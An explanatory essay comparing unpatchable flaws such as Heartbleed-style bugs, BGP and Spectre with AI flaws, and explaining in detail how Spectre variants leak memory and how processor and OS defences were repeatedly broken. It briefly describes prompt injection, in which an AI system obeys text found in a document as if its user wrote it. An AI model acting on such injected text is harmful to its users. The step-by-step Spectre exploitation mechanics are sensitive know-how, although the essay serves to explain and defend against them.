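# Vulnerabilities that cannot be patched: Spectre, the Border Gateway Protocol and what they suggest for AI flaws

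## What a patch does, and why some flaws have none

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do harm the owner meant to prevent, such as reading private data or shutting down a service. Most are mistakes that the maker removes by changing a little code, but a few have remained for years despite every attempt to remove them. Spectre, a family of attacks on processors, exploits the way a chip works ahead on guesses to save time. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which the internet's networks announce which addresses they can reach, has no built-in check that an announcement is true. AI systems have since added new candidates, above all prompt injection, in which a system obeys text in a document or web page as if its user had written it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI flaws with Spectre and BGP and recommends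 much the same defences for them. Whether that advice is sound depends largely on why a flaw is hard to fix, which is easiest to understand by first looking at a bug that was easy to fix.

### A missing length check

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can read what should be secret, alter what should stay as it is, or stop what should keep running. An exploit is the input, program or procedure the attacker uses to do this. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects the vulnerability.

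The Heartbleed bug shows all three. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Computers with an encrypted connection can check that it is still open by exchanging "heartbeats", in which one sends a short message and the other returns a copy. The message starts with a type (one byte) and the length of the text (two bytes), followed by the text and at least 16 bytes of padding. OpenSSL's code read the stated length, set aside that much memory for a reply and copied that many bytes into it. It never compared the stated length with the size of the message it had received. An attacker could therefore send a single byte of text, state its length as 65,535, and receive the byte back along with whatever was next to it in the other machine's memory. OpenSSL (2014) put the leak at up to 64 kilobytes, and the leaked memory could include the private keys that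 the encryption depended on.

Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, recorded the repair two days before the public advisory. The new check adds one byte for the type, two for the length field, the declared length itself and 16 for the padding, and discards the message if the total exceeds the size of the message received. Henson put this check, with a couple of smaller ones, into both places where OpenSSL handled heartbeats. A comment beside it cites section 4 of the heartbeat standard, so the correct behaviour was already specified and the programmers had only failed to implement it.

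No legitimate heartbeat declares more text than it carries, so the check can stop every message that exploits the bug without blocking any that someone needs.

OpenSSL also advised users who could not upgrade at once to rebuild the library with heartbeats switched off, which closes the hole but removes the feature. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) make the same distinction in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST. An organisation can accept a risk, mitigate it, transfer it (by buying insurance, say) or avoid it by removing the software. They write that only a patch or an upgrade eliminates the vulnerability without removing functionality. Their "mitigate" includes patching. Engineers also use "mitigation" more narrowly, for a change that blocks some attacks or makes them harder while the underlying flaw remains. This narrower sense is the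 one that matters where no patch exists.

### Three reasons a flaw may have no patch

Some flaws come with a feature that people are unwilling to lose. Spectre is the standard example, because the guessing that leaks secrets also gives modern processors much of their speed. This matters less when something else can replace the feature. In December 2025 the database company MongoDB disclosed a flaw in its handling of zlib, one of three methods its servers use to compress network traffic. In the company's notice, *Zlib improper handling of header length (CVE-2025-14847)*, Clevyyy advised customers who could not upgrade to turn zlib off and use one of the other two methods. Processor makers have no ready alternative to guessing that gives the same speed.

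Other flaws are in systems that many independent parties would have to replace together. Fixing Heartbleed also required many people to act, but upgrading a server stopped the leak there immediately, even if nobody else upgraded. The server's owner still had to replace any keys that might already have leaked. With BGP, a network's protection also depends on its neighbours. A network that checks every announcement it receives can still lose traffic because other networks accepted a false one. Early adopters therefore do all the work of upgrading but get only part of the benefit, which discourages networks from going first. Sinha and colleagues call the protocol inherently insecure and too entrenched to replace.

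For other flaws, nobody can state the correct behaviour precisely enough to enforce it. OpenSSL's programmers could fix their flaw with a check that compared two numbers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on attack tests at Microsoft, reports that there is no such definite test for harmful output from an AI model. Harm is subjective, and judging it takes a detailed policy covering many situations. Even with a policy, the testers often cannot tell how likely a given prompt is to produce the bad output again, or why it did so the first time. Prompt injection poses a similar problem. An assistant that reads its user's mail should act on some of the requests it finds there and ignore others, but no one can separate the two with a check as simple as OpenSSL's.

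A flaw can have more than one of these causes, and each calls for a different remedy: a new way to supply the feature, a way to reward early adopters, or a better specification.

### One bug, a class of bugs, and three meanings of "unfixable"

Security people keep two lists, and the difference between them is important in arguments about unpatchable flaws. A CVE entry names one vulnerability in a specific product or in code that several products share, such as Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160). A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry, from the list published by the American non-profit MITRE, names a type of mistake. Heartbleed belongs to CWE-130, in which a program mishandles a length field that doesn't match the data it describes.

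The MongoDB flaw belongs to the same class. More than eleven years after Heartbleed, a function that unpacked compressed messages returned the size of the memory set aside for the result instead of the size of the result, so strangers could read the leftover contents of that memory. The fix proposed in MongoDB's *[Security] Additional hardening for zlib decompression re CVE-2025-14847* changes one line. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, another public database, lists 222 vulnerabilities under CWE-130. Nobody has eliminated even this ordinary class of bug, because programmers keep making the mistake and each patch fixes only one instance.

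In one sense, then, CWE-130 has no fix either, but each instance of it does. A programmer who finds a bad length field can repair that program completely and knows how to avoid the error in the next one. With an unpatchable vulnerability, blocking one attack leaves in place the flaw that makes others possible, and no available change removes that flaw without giving up the function or replacing the system that contains it.

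The CVE Program's rules contain a rough test for whether a flaw lies in a product or in the specification it follows. When several products are vulnerable because they follow the same specification, each faulty product gets its own CVE entry if a secure way of following it exists, because each maker made its own mistake. If no secure way exists, a single entry covers them all, because the fault is in the specification. The rules call for an entry whether or not a fix is available.

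People often say a flaw "cannot be fixed" when they mean one of two weaker claims. The first is that nobody has fixed it yet, or at least not on the machine in question. MongoDB issued patched releases for six lines of its software, but its notice lists every version of three older lines, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2, as vulnerable and lists no patched release for them. The repair is known, but owners of the older lines do not have it in a form they can install. Delay matters even where a patch exists. The flaw's catalogue entry appeared on 19 December 2025, and by 29 December, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-14847*, the flaw was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already using.

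The other weaker claim is that the fix costs too much. Souppaya and Scarfone describe machines that must run without interruption, and regulated equipment whose maker has to test and certify every change first. They call systems that an organisation cannot easily patch "unpatchable assets", a term that describes the machine and not the flaw. Heartbleed would stay open for years on such a machine, although its repair is a few lines long. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend repeating the cost-benefit analysis periodically to see whether the asset is still worth the expense of protecting.

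There is no sharp line between flaws that cannot be fixed and flaws whose fix would require giving up too much. Anyone can end a vulnerability by switching the product off, and in its entry for the MongoDB flaw, NIST tells users to do this if no mitigation is available. Chipmakers could eliminate Spectre by building slower processors. Whether a flaw counts as unpatchable therefore depends on what people refuse to give up and what alternatives exist at the time.

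### What defenders do instead

Sinha and colleagues describe the industry's usual response to such flaws as a combination of patching specific known exploits, adding safeguards so that attacks require more time, money, skill, access or other resources, and keeping several layers of defence. This layering, called defence in depth, is meant to ensure that the failure of one layer does not by itself cause a loss.

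The reasoning behind this is economic. In the simplest model an attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that it succeeds, *G* the attacker's gain from success and *C* the cost of trying. Take a gain of $10,000 and a success rate of one in a thousand. A try is then worth $10 on average, and the attack pays if a try costs less than that. Defenders can work on any of the three terms. Filters lower *p*. Keeping valuable data away from the exposed system lowers *G*. Blocking a known exploit raises *C*, since the attacker has to find another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the aim of practical security in these terms: push the cost of a successful attack well beyond what the attacker would gain from it.

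The model is incomplete. Defenders cannot guess how much a government's spies may value a particular target, and an exploit that took months to develop costs little per victim once its owner can use it on thousands. Costs also fall over time. The CVE Program's rules allow for this, citing older encryption methods that became insecure because computers got faster. An attack that was unprofitable when the defender did the calculation may become profitable a few years later, even if the flaw hasn't changed.

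In theory, layers of defense can greatly reduce *p*, the chance that a single attack succeeds. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. That is nearly safe against an attacker with one try, but attackers on the internet seldom have to stop at one. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

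| Independent layers, each missing 10% | Success per try | At least one success in 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | In 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Each added layer makes a try ten times less likely to succeed, but an attacker can cancel that by making ten times as many tries. The price of a try therefore matters a great deal. At one cent each, 1,000 tries cost $10, which is well worth spending for a 63% chance at $10,000. If a try costs $50, or if the third failure locks the account, the same three layers may well be enough. The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent. An attacker who sends the same message 1,000 times to a system that always responds the same way gains nothing after the first try, while one who learns from each refusal should do better than the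 table's figures.

The assumption that the layers are independent is shakier. Products from different companies often contain the same code, and the CVE Program has a rule that a flaw in shared code gets a single CVE entry. Two layers built on the same library can fail on the same input. The protective layer may also add a weakness of its own. MITRE's examples for CWE-130 include a web application firewall, a product meant to shield websites, that used too much memory when a request declared a large body but contained none. Layers also interact. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are secure alone can be vulnerable in combination, though they add that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

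Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let through many more attacks. If none of the three layers can recognise 1% of attacks, and they fail independently on the rest, about 1.1% of attacks get through all three when each layer alone misses 10%. That is nearly eleven times the 0.1% expected from fully independent layers, and testing each layer alone would not reveal the difference. The share that gets through in practice can be much higher, because a miss rate depends on the mix of attacks the testers used, and attackers choose their own mix. An attacker who discovers the unrecognised kind will send only that kind, and the three layers will stop none of it.

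## How Spectre leaks secrets, and why no general fix exists

Spectre is a way of reading memory that a program is supposed to keep private. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues described it in *Spectre Attacks* in January 2018, and researchers at Google's Project Zero found much of it independently. The attack works even if the victim program has no programming mistakes. It relies on two features of nearly every fast processor: a small store of recently used data, and a mechanism for starting work before it is certain the program will need the result.

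### Caches, guesses and discarded work

Many of a program's instructions need data from the computer's main memory, which is slow. Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) point out in conference slides, also titled *Spectre Attacks*, that clock rates had mostly stopped rising by 2004 and that the delay in fetching from main memory has hardly improved. Chip designers therefore looked for ways to wait less often and to do useful work while waiting.

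Processors have caches so that they wait less often for data from main memory. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the chip that keeps copies of recently used data in blocks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. A byte in the nearest cache arrives within a few ticks of the processor's clock. A byte from main memory can take several hundred ticks, and the processor then keeps a copy of the whole line in case the program needs it again. The cache affects how long a program takes to run, but not its results.

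Speculative execution makes use of the remaining waiting time. Suppose a program does one thing if *x* is less than 16 and another if it isn't, and the 16 is still being fetched from main memory. The processor saves a copy of its registers (the few values it is working on), guesses which way the comparison will go, and continues down that path. It bases the guess on the branch predictor, a part of the chip that records how earlier comparisons turned out. If the guess is right, the processor has done useful work when it would otherwise have been idle. If the guess is wrong, it restores the saved registers, discards the work and takes the other path, having lost little time compared with waiting.

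After a wrong guess, the processor restores the registers, so the program's results are still correct. Designers therefore considered wrong guesses harmless. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, and restoring the registers doesn't remove it. Anyone who can time a read from memory can find out whether the data is there.

A leak through timing or some other physical effect, instead of the intended output, is called a side channel. Researchers had used side channels to extract encryption keys since the 1990s. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) explains why few people outside cryptography worried about them. The older attacks could only observe computations that a program actually performed, so hardening the few routines that handled keys was enough. Spectre makes the processor perform computations that the program would never perform, and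 these can involve any data in the program's memory, even data that no routine is using at the time.

### Reading past the end of an array

Imagine a program that holds an array of 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15, and looks up an entry when someone sends it a number, *x*. The attacker can send any number. A secret byte with the value 75 happens to lie 4,000 bytes after the start of the array. The program contains these two lines:

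```
if (x < length)
    y = probe[array[x] * 512];
```

The first line is a bounds check, the kind of protection missing in Heartbleed. A request with *x* = 4,000 fails the check, so the program never uses the secret. The second line reads a value from the array and uses it to look up an entry in a bigger table, the probe array. That table has 256 entries, one for each value a byte can have, spaced 512 bytes apart so that no two share a cache line. These sizes come from the demonstration program that Kocher and colleagues published. The attack goes as follows.

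1. The attacker removes all 256 probe entries from the cache, which takes one instruction per entry on Intel and AMD chips.
2. The attacker sends five valid numbers. The check passes each time, and the branch predictor's record now favours a pass.
3. The attacker removes the array's length from the cache and sends *x* = 4,000. To do the comparison, the processor has to fetch the length from main memory.
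4. During the wait, the processor follows the prediction that the check will pass. It reads the byte at position 4,000, which is 75, multiplies it by 512 to get 38,400, and requests the data at that position in the probe array.
5. The length arrives. As 4,000 is not less than 16, the processor discards the 75 and everything it computed from it. The line that holds probe entry 75 stays in the cache.
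6. The attacker reads all 256 probe entries and times each read. Entry 75 comes back quickly and the others slowly, so the secret is 75.

The attacker then sends 4,001 to get the next byte. The bounds check worked as intended throughout, and the program never returned a wrong result.

The timings are noisy, so the demonstration program repeats the whole procedure up to 999 times for each byte, stopping early once one value has a clear lead. It counts a read as fast if it takes 80 ticks or fewer. It reads the entries in scrambled order because processors detect regular patterns of reading and fetch the next item in advance, which would produce false hits. It ignores the entry that the valid requests brought into the cache. The attacker also needs to be able to read the probe array, for instance because attacker and victim share a library. If they share nothing, the attacker can fill the cache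 with other data and see which part of it the victim's read pushed out.

The unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 tablet with an Intel i7-4650U processor. Fewer than one byte in 10,000 was wrong, according to the abridged version of the paper by Kocher, Horn and colleagues, also titled *Spectre Attacks*. The team found the flaw in every processor they tested that executes speculatively, including five generations of Intel processors (Ivy Bridge, Haswell, Broadwell, Skylake and Kaby Lake), AMD's Ryzen, and several ARM-based chips of the kind used in phones. Vulnerable code is hard to recognise because the check and the lookup can be far apart in the program. On the Surface's chip, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between them.

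### Steering the victim into other code

The bounds-check attack, known as variant 1, works only if the victim contains a suitable check. In variant 2, the attacker chooses what code the processor runs when it guesses wrong.

Programs often contain indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program looks up as it runs, for example to call whichever function suits the data. For these, the predictor has to supply an address, not just a yes or no. It keeps a table of where earlier jumps went, and to save space it uses only some of the digits of each address. In tests on Intel chips, Kocher and colleagues found that the predictor ignored which program had made a jump, so one program could train the predictor's guesses for another program on the same core.

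The attacker starts by searching the victim's memory for a gadget, a piece of existing code that would leak data if it ran at the right moment. A gadget can be as short as two instructions. The first adds the value at an address the attacker controls to a number the attacker also controls, and the second reads memory at the resulting address. This does the same job as the probe lookup in variant 1. The attacker can control both the address and the number fairly easily, because programs routinely call functions while parts of their input are still in the registers.

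Next, the attacker's program repeatedly jumps to the gadget's address in its own memory, which trains the processor to predict that address. What is stored there, if anything, doesn't matter. When the victim reaches an indirect branch and has to wait for the true destination, the processor guesses the gadget's address and runs the gadget, which leaves a trace in the cache before the correct address arrives.

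To demonstrate the attack, Kocher and colleagues wrote a small Windows program that combined a secret key with the contents of a file, and did nothing to make it easier to attack. They found a usable gadget in nine bytes of ntdll.dll, a library that Windows programs share. An attack of this type on a Windows program read 41 bytes a second. Another attack, from inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer like those cloud companies rent out), read the host machine's memory at 1,809 bytes a second. Both rates are slow, but they are fast enough to steal a 256-bit encryption key, which is only 32 bytes long.

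### Why Meltdown had a fix

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) described another processor attack at the same time. Several of the researchers worked on both. Meltdown also reads a secret during work that the processor later discards, and recovers it from the cache. In 2018 it was more alarming than Spectre, but it turned out to be much easier to stop.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and can access all of the computer's memory. To make switching between programs and the kernel fast, operating systems included the kernel's memory addresses in every program's address space (the set of addresses a program can refer to) and marked them as off limits. On the Intel processors that Lipp and colleagues tested, an ordinary program could still try to read a kernel byte, and the processor would fetch it and begin computing with it before enforcing the restriction. The read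 then failed, but by then a probe lookup had recorded the byte in the cache. The attack read up to 503 kilobytes a second, with 0.02% of bytes wrong. At that speed, copying a gigabyte takes about 33 minutes, compared with about 28 hours for the bounds-check attack at 10 kilobytes a second.

The software fix gives the kernel its own page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. While an ordinary program runs, most kernel memory has no address, so the processor can't fetch it too early. Researchers had already designed this change, called KAISER, to block a different attack. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it stopped Meltdown on Linux, except for a few kilobytes that Intel's design requires to stay visible. These contain no passwords or keys, though they may reveal where the kernel is in memory. The drawback, as *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and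 Meltdown* (2018) explains, is an extra switch of page tables every time a program calls the kernel and every time the kernel returns.

Intel also announced in 2018 that future processors would have a built-in defence against Meltdown. *Fallout* (2019) questioned whether kernel data was safe on those chips and whether their owners could safely turn off the software fix, so the search for similar leaks continued. Still, Meltdown had a definite cause that both software and hardware fixes could address.

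The flaw arose because the processor checked too late whether a program was allowed to read kernel memory. The processor's design already barred ordinary programs from doing so, and the page tables held the information needed to enforce that rule. One hardware fix that Lipp and colleagues proposed was to reserve the upper half of all addresses for the kernel, so that the processor could tell from the address alone whether to allow a read. They expected this to slow the processor very little.

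There is no such rule for Spectre to break. In the bounds-check attack, the program reads its own memory, which the processor is supposed to allow. Only the program's author knows that position 4,000 is out of bounds, because to the processor the array's length is a number like any other. In their 2019 slides, Kocher and colleagues ask whether Spectre is a bug at all. The predictor learns from past behaviour as it should, the processor restores its registers correctly, and the specification allows caches to keep what they hold. Every part of the system meets its specification, but no specification requires that discarded work leave no trace. By the test in the CVE Program's rules, the fault therefore lies in the specification and not in any one product.

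### The case that software cannot solve it

McIlroy and colleagues, engineers at Google, spent much of 2018 trying to protect V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript from web pages, against Spectre. They concluded that code running on the processors of the time could read everything in its own address space, whatever protections the programming language provided, and that no known set of software defences would fully prevent this. Their argument has three main steps.

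The first step concerns time. A processor optimisation makes some operations faster depending on what happened before, so running time carries information about the past. The obvious response is to deprive untrusted code of an accurate clock. The gap between finding data in the nearest cache and finding it in the next one is about 3 nanoseconds, while the clocks that programming languages offer often tick only once every 1,000 nanoseconds. But small differences add up. If *d* is the difference that one operation makes and *R* is the length of a clock tick, an attacker who repeats the operation *n* times can see the difference once

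*n* × *d* > *R*

With these figures, 334 repetitions are enough. McIlroy and colleagues prove a version of this for any clock that keeps the right time on average and never strays from it by more than a fixed amount. Making the clock coarser slows the attack without stopping it. Their attack leaked over 1,000 bytes a second in C++ with a precise timer, and over 10 bytes a second in JavaScript with a coarse one.

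Removing the clock altogether is hard because a program can make its own by having one thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) count continuously while another reads the count. The processor can't hide the timing differences by adding delays either. To hide every difference from an accurate clock, the delays would have to cancel all the time that the processor's optimisations save, which would make the optimisations pointless.

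The bounds-check attack lets an attacker read past the end of an array, but exploiting type checks gives more freedom. Programs store numbers and memory addresses in the same form and rely on checks to tell them apart. If one type of object holds an address in its second slot and another holds an ordinary number there, an attacker can train the predictor with objects of the first type, then supply one of the second type with a chosen number in the slot. The predictor wrongly predicts the first type, so the processor treats the number as an address and reads whatever is stored there. McIlroy and colleagues list eight common features of programming languages that an attacker could exploit in similar ways, including function calls and array bounds checks. They call the result a universal read gadget, a procedure that takes any address in the program's memory and returns the data stored there.

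They built such gadgets for C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. This is strong evidence for the claim about existing processors, although working attacks in three languages do not prove that every possible language has the same problem. Spectre only lets an attacker read data, but the attacker may be able to steal a password and use it to change data.

The team tested several defences by building them into V8 and measuring the slowdown on Octane, a standard set of JavaScript tests.

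| Defence | What it protects against | Slowdown on Octane |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch, which makes later reads wait | Variant 1 | 2.8 times (up to 5 on some tests) |
| Replacing indirect jumps with a sequence that traps the wrong guess | Variant 2 | 1.52 times |
| Forcing array positions back within bounds | Variant 1, arrays only | 10% |
| Spoiling the address of every read after a wrong guess | Variant 1, including type checks | 19% |

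The team calls the method in the last row poisoning. The compiler, which translates a program into the processor's instructions, sets aside one register that holds 1 as long as the processor is on the right path. After each branch, added arithmetic recomputes the branch's condition and sets the register to 0 if the processor is on the wrong path. The program multiplies every address by the register's value before reading from that address. In the earlier example, a wrong guess would then make the processor read address 0 instead of the secret. McIlroy and colleagues sketch a proof that this works against variant 1 in their mathematical model of a processor, provided address 0 holds nothing secret.

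An optimisation can accidentally remove even a proven defence. The extra multiplication changes nothing on the correct path, so a compiler can treat it as redundant. An engineer working on V8 unknowingly removed some of the Spectre protections by adding an optimisation.

Poisoning also does nothing against variant 2, because the attacker can send the processor to a point in the code where no added instruction will reset the register. Variant 4 was even harder to defend against. Processors sometimes carry out a read before an earlier write to the same place has finished, guessing that the two are unrelated. If the guess is wrong, the read briefly returns old data. A programmer or compiler would have to assume that any value just stored might not be there yet. Protecting only the temporary values that V8's compiler keeps in memory would have meant redesigning part of the compiler, which might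 have taken years with no guarantee of catching everything. The team's attack through variant 4 succeeded at most 20% of the time, but they found no effective way to prevent it in software. Chrome's engineers decided to put websites in separate processes, each with its own address space, and no longer relied on the language to keep secrets apart.

The three steps aren't equally strong. The claim about defences is based on what one expert team had found by early 2019. The argument about clocks is close to a general law: a processor with optimisations will have timing differences, and programs will be able to measure them. But it only shows that a channel exists. For a leak, a secret also has to get into the channel, which happens in Spectre because the processor uses data from a wrong guess before it knows the guess was wrong. A processor that prevented this could still have caches and timing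 differences. McIlroy and colleagues don't rule out such a design, and they call protection in future hardware a completely open problem.

### Could new processors hide or delay the leak?

The simplest redesign is a processor that never executes instructions speculatively. Kocher and colleagues accept that this would work but expect it to make processors much slower. The 2.8-fold slowdown from putting a barrier at every branch in V8 gives a rough idea of how much slower, but that figure is for JavaScript on existing chips, not for a processor designed from the start to work without speculation.

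A less drastic fix is to put data from speculative reads in a separate buffer and move it into the cache only after the processor confirms its guess. In the example, entry 75 would then never reach the cache. Kocher and colleagues argued in their original paper that data could still leak, because the time speculative work takes depends on what the cache already contains. An attacker could load only probe entries 0 to 127 into the cache beforehand. If the secret is 75, the hidden lookup finishes quickly, and any speculative work that depends on it starts sooner. That work may occupy the chip's multiplication circuit or its connection to memory, and another program can detect the difference in timing. The attacker learns that the secret is below 128, and seven more rounds of halving are enough to identify it. The team had not built this attack, since the processors they tested were vulnerable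 to easier ones.

Delaying the use of the data addresses the cause more directly. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a processor could track which values came from speculative reads and not use them in any operation that might reveal them until it has confirmed the guess. It could still run ahead on everything else. In the example, it would read the 75 but delay the probe lookup. Designers would have to know every operation that can leak, and programs that often use one value to find the next would lose some of the benefit of running ahead.

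Recent work suggests that protection can slow programs very little if software marks where the processor needs to apply it. *dfence* (2026) combines a small hardware change with fine-grained barriers that software inserts into a program. It reports an average slowdown of less than 1% on Proteus, a processor core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, which is lower than the slowdown from the standard protections used for comparison. It also reports protection against variant 1, variant 4 and a close relative of variant 4, and presents a formal method, proved correct, for checking that a program has its barriers in the right places.

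This weakens the pessimistic conclusion from 2019 considerably. McIlroy and colleagues had found no effective software defence against Variant 4, and here a modest change to the hardware protects against it with little slowdown. The figure is only loosely comparable with V8's slowdowns because the processor and test programs differ, and an average from one core doesn't show how much the same change would slow a large commercial chip that speculates much further ahead. Variant 2 is also missing from the list of attacks that *dfence* covers. This is an important gap because an attacker who can choose where the processor goes next may be able to jump past a barrier, as McIlroy and colleagues noted of older barriers.

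Such a design also needs programs that contain the barriers, so software companies would have to recompile old programs to add them. A processor already in use cannot enforce a barrier that its circuits don't support, so its owner depends on whatever protection the manufacturer and the operating system provide through updates.

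## Eight years of Spectre defences in processors and operating systems

Chipmakers and software companies have shipped defences against Spectre since January 2018, and researchers have been breaking them for almost as long. Defences against the bounds-check attack (variant 1) generally work where programmers apply them, so the main problem is how much they slow programs down. Variant 2, in which the attacker chooses what code the processor runs when it guesses wrong, has been much harder to stop. Almost every major defence against it has failed at least once, usually because its designers made a false assumption about the branch predictor.

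### Barriers and masks for the bounds-check attack

The crudest defence against variant 1 is a speculation barrier, an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead until it has settled earlier comparisons. According to figures in *dfence*, putting barriers on every branch makes the programs in SPEC2017, a standard set of processor tests, take about four times as long. Masking slows programs less. The LLVM compiler can add a form of it called speculative load hardening, which works much like the poisoning that Google's engineers tried in V8. At first it masked only the addresses or results of memory reads. Researchers found that other instructions could leak too, and a version that covers all of them makes the same tests take about 2.5 times as long.

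Linux's developers avoid most of this slowdown by protecting only the checks that they or their scanning tools have identified as risky, so any risky check they miss stays unprotected.

The new instruction that *dfence* proposes is more selective than a barrier. It applies to one register, and the processor withholds that register's value from later instructions until it has resolved its earlier guesses. Instructions that don't need that value can run ahead. Because the processor tracks its own guesses, the instruction also works against variant 4, which software masking cannot detect. The tool that checks where programmers have put the instruction gives each register two labels, one for the value it holds in normal execution and one for the value it might briefly hold after a wrong guess. Anything a program reads from memory counts as secret under the second label, and the tool rejects a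 program that uses such a value as an address before the new instruction has made it safe.

The reported slowdown of less than 1% can't be compared with the SPEC2017 figures, because it was measured on cryptographic programs, whose programmers already mark secrets and avoid timing leaks. The older masking method slowed those programs by at most 9%, and the existing switch against variant 4 slowed them by up to 56%. The instruction is therefore a modest improvement over masking and a large one over the switch. How much it would slow ordinary software is still unknown.

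### Retpoline and the trouble with returns

The first widely used defence against variant 2 was retpoline, which Google published in 2018. It uses the separate way processors predict returns. When a function finishes, the program returns to the instruction after the call. The processor keeps a short list of recent return addresses, the return stack buffer, and predicts each return from the top of the list. Retpoline replaces every indirect jump with a return and first puts the address of a loop that does nothing on the list. If the processor runs ahead, it stays in that loop until it knows the real destination.

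Intel and AMD also offered a hardware defence, Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), meant to stop ordinary programs from influencing the kernel's predictions. In *Branch History Injection*, Barberis, Frigo and colleagues found that IBRS was so slow that Linux used retpoline even on some chips that supported IBRS, such as Intel's Core i9-9900K.

Retpoline is safe only if the processor uses nothing but the list to predict returns. Wikner and Razavi (2022), in *RETBLEED*, showed that many Intel and AMD chips sometimes use another predictor. The list holds a limited number of addresses, so a long chain of nested calls pushes out the older ones. When an affected Intel chip runs out of entries, it falls back on the predictor for indirect jumps, which the attacker can train. An affected AMD chip can treat a return as an indirect jump whatever the list contains. The attack read kernel memory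 at 219 bytes a second on Intel's Coffee Lake processors and 3.9 kilobytes a second on AMD's Zen 2.

The fix for the affected Intel chips was to go back to IBRS. AMD introduced jmp2ret, which sends every return in the kernel through a single shared return instruction. Each time the kernel takes over from an ordinary program, it cleans the predictor's entry for that instruction.

This cleaning helps only if attackers have to plant their false predictions before the kernel takes over. Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi (2023), in *INCEPTION*, found a way to plant them afterwards. AMD's processors predict the type of the next instruction before decoding it, so an attacker can train the chip to predict a function call where the kernel has an unrelated instruction. The chip then adds a return address for this nonexistent call to its list and detects the error only later. This happens while the kernel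 is running, after it has cleaned the predictor.

The attack read 39 bytes a second on AMD's then-new Zen 4 with every available defence switched on. In 6 of 10 trials, it obtained the file containing the root password hash in about 40 minutes. The hash is a scrambled form of the administrator's password, and an attacker who has it can test guesses at the password on another machine.

AMD responded with saferet, which puts a safe address on top of the list immediately before each return in the kernel. Any address planted earlier should then have no effect, and an attacker could interfere only during the two instructions that remain.

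### Separating the kernel's predictions from everyone else's

Intel had meanwhile built a faster version of IBRS into its newer chips. Enhanced IBRS, or eIBRS, is meant to keep the predictions a chip learns from ordinary programs separate from those it uses in the kernel. Linux and Windows stopped using retpoline on chips with eIBRS because retpoline was slower.

Barberis and colleagues broke this defence in 2022. To predict a jump that can go to several places, the processor looks up the jump's address together with a record of recent jumps. Intel had separated the predicted destinations but not the record. An attacker's program could prepare the record and then call the kernel, whose next indirect jump would match the wrong entry and run a gadget. The attack read 160 bytes a second. Barberis and colleagues recommended going back to retpoline even on the newest chips and switching off unprivileged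 eBPF, a feature that let ordinary users load small programs into the kernel.

In 2024 the same research group, VUSec at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, carried out the attack without eBPF, which many people had thought impractical. Intel then recommended erasing the record on every entry to the kernel, or isolating it in hardware on chips that can do so.

Barberis and colleagues at VUSec had warned that even complete isolation might not be enough, because the kernel's own code could train the kernel's predictions. The group confirmed this in 2025 in *Training Solo*. One attack uses filters that any Linux user can install to restrict a program's requests to the kernel. The filters run inside the kernel, so an attacker can use them to shape the record of jumps there. The attack leaked 1.7 kilobytes a second. The group also found that on several generations of Intel chips, jumps with a fixed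 destination could train the predictions for indirect jumps, which allowed a leak of 17 kilobytes a second.

Intel added an instruction that stops earlier jumps from influencing later predictions. Intel and Linux engineers addressed the problem with fixed jumps by moving indirect jumps to the upper half of each cache line, where the fault does not occur. In *Spectre-v2 Domain Isolation* (2025), AMD said it believed the techniques did not apply to its products.

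On the same day in May 2025, Intel announced an update for another flaw in its isolation. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) had shown that the predictor is updated after a slight delay. If the processor enters the kernel before an update from the attacker's program arrives, it can label the attacker's prediction as the kernel's. The attack worked on six generations of Intel chips and leaked data at up to about 5,700 bytes a second. The Xen project, which makes software for running virtual machines, told its users that software could not stop the attack (Xen, 2025). They had to wait for new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its manufacturer can update.

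These failures have different causes. Mislabelling a late update is an ordinary bug, which Intel could correct without changing what the isolation was meant to do. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found another bug of this kind. Faulty microcode caused an Intel barrier meant to wipe all indirect predictions to leave some return predictions in place. Training the kernel through its own filters is a deeper problem, because it would work even if the isolation did exactly what Intel intended. *SpecIBT* (2026) lists both kinds of cause, implementation mistakes and overly optimistic assumptions, along with bad compromises between security and speed.

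Cloud computing adds another boundary to protect, because a cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, under a program called a hypervisor. Existing defences stopped a virtual machine from steering the host's kernel but left a gap in protecting the ordinary host programs that imitate disks and network cards for it. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich exploited this gap with an attack called VMScape. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the attack read 32 bytes a second from the host and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. It affected AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's older Coffee Lake processors.

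### An interrupt between cleaning and use

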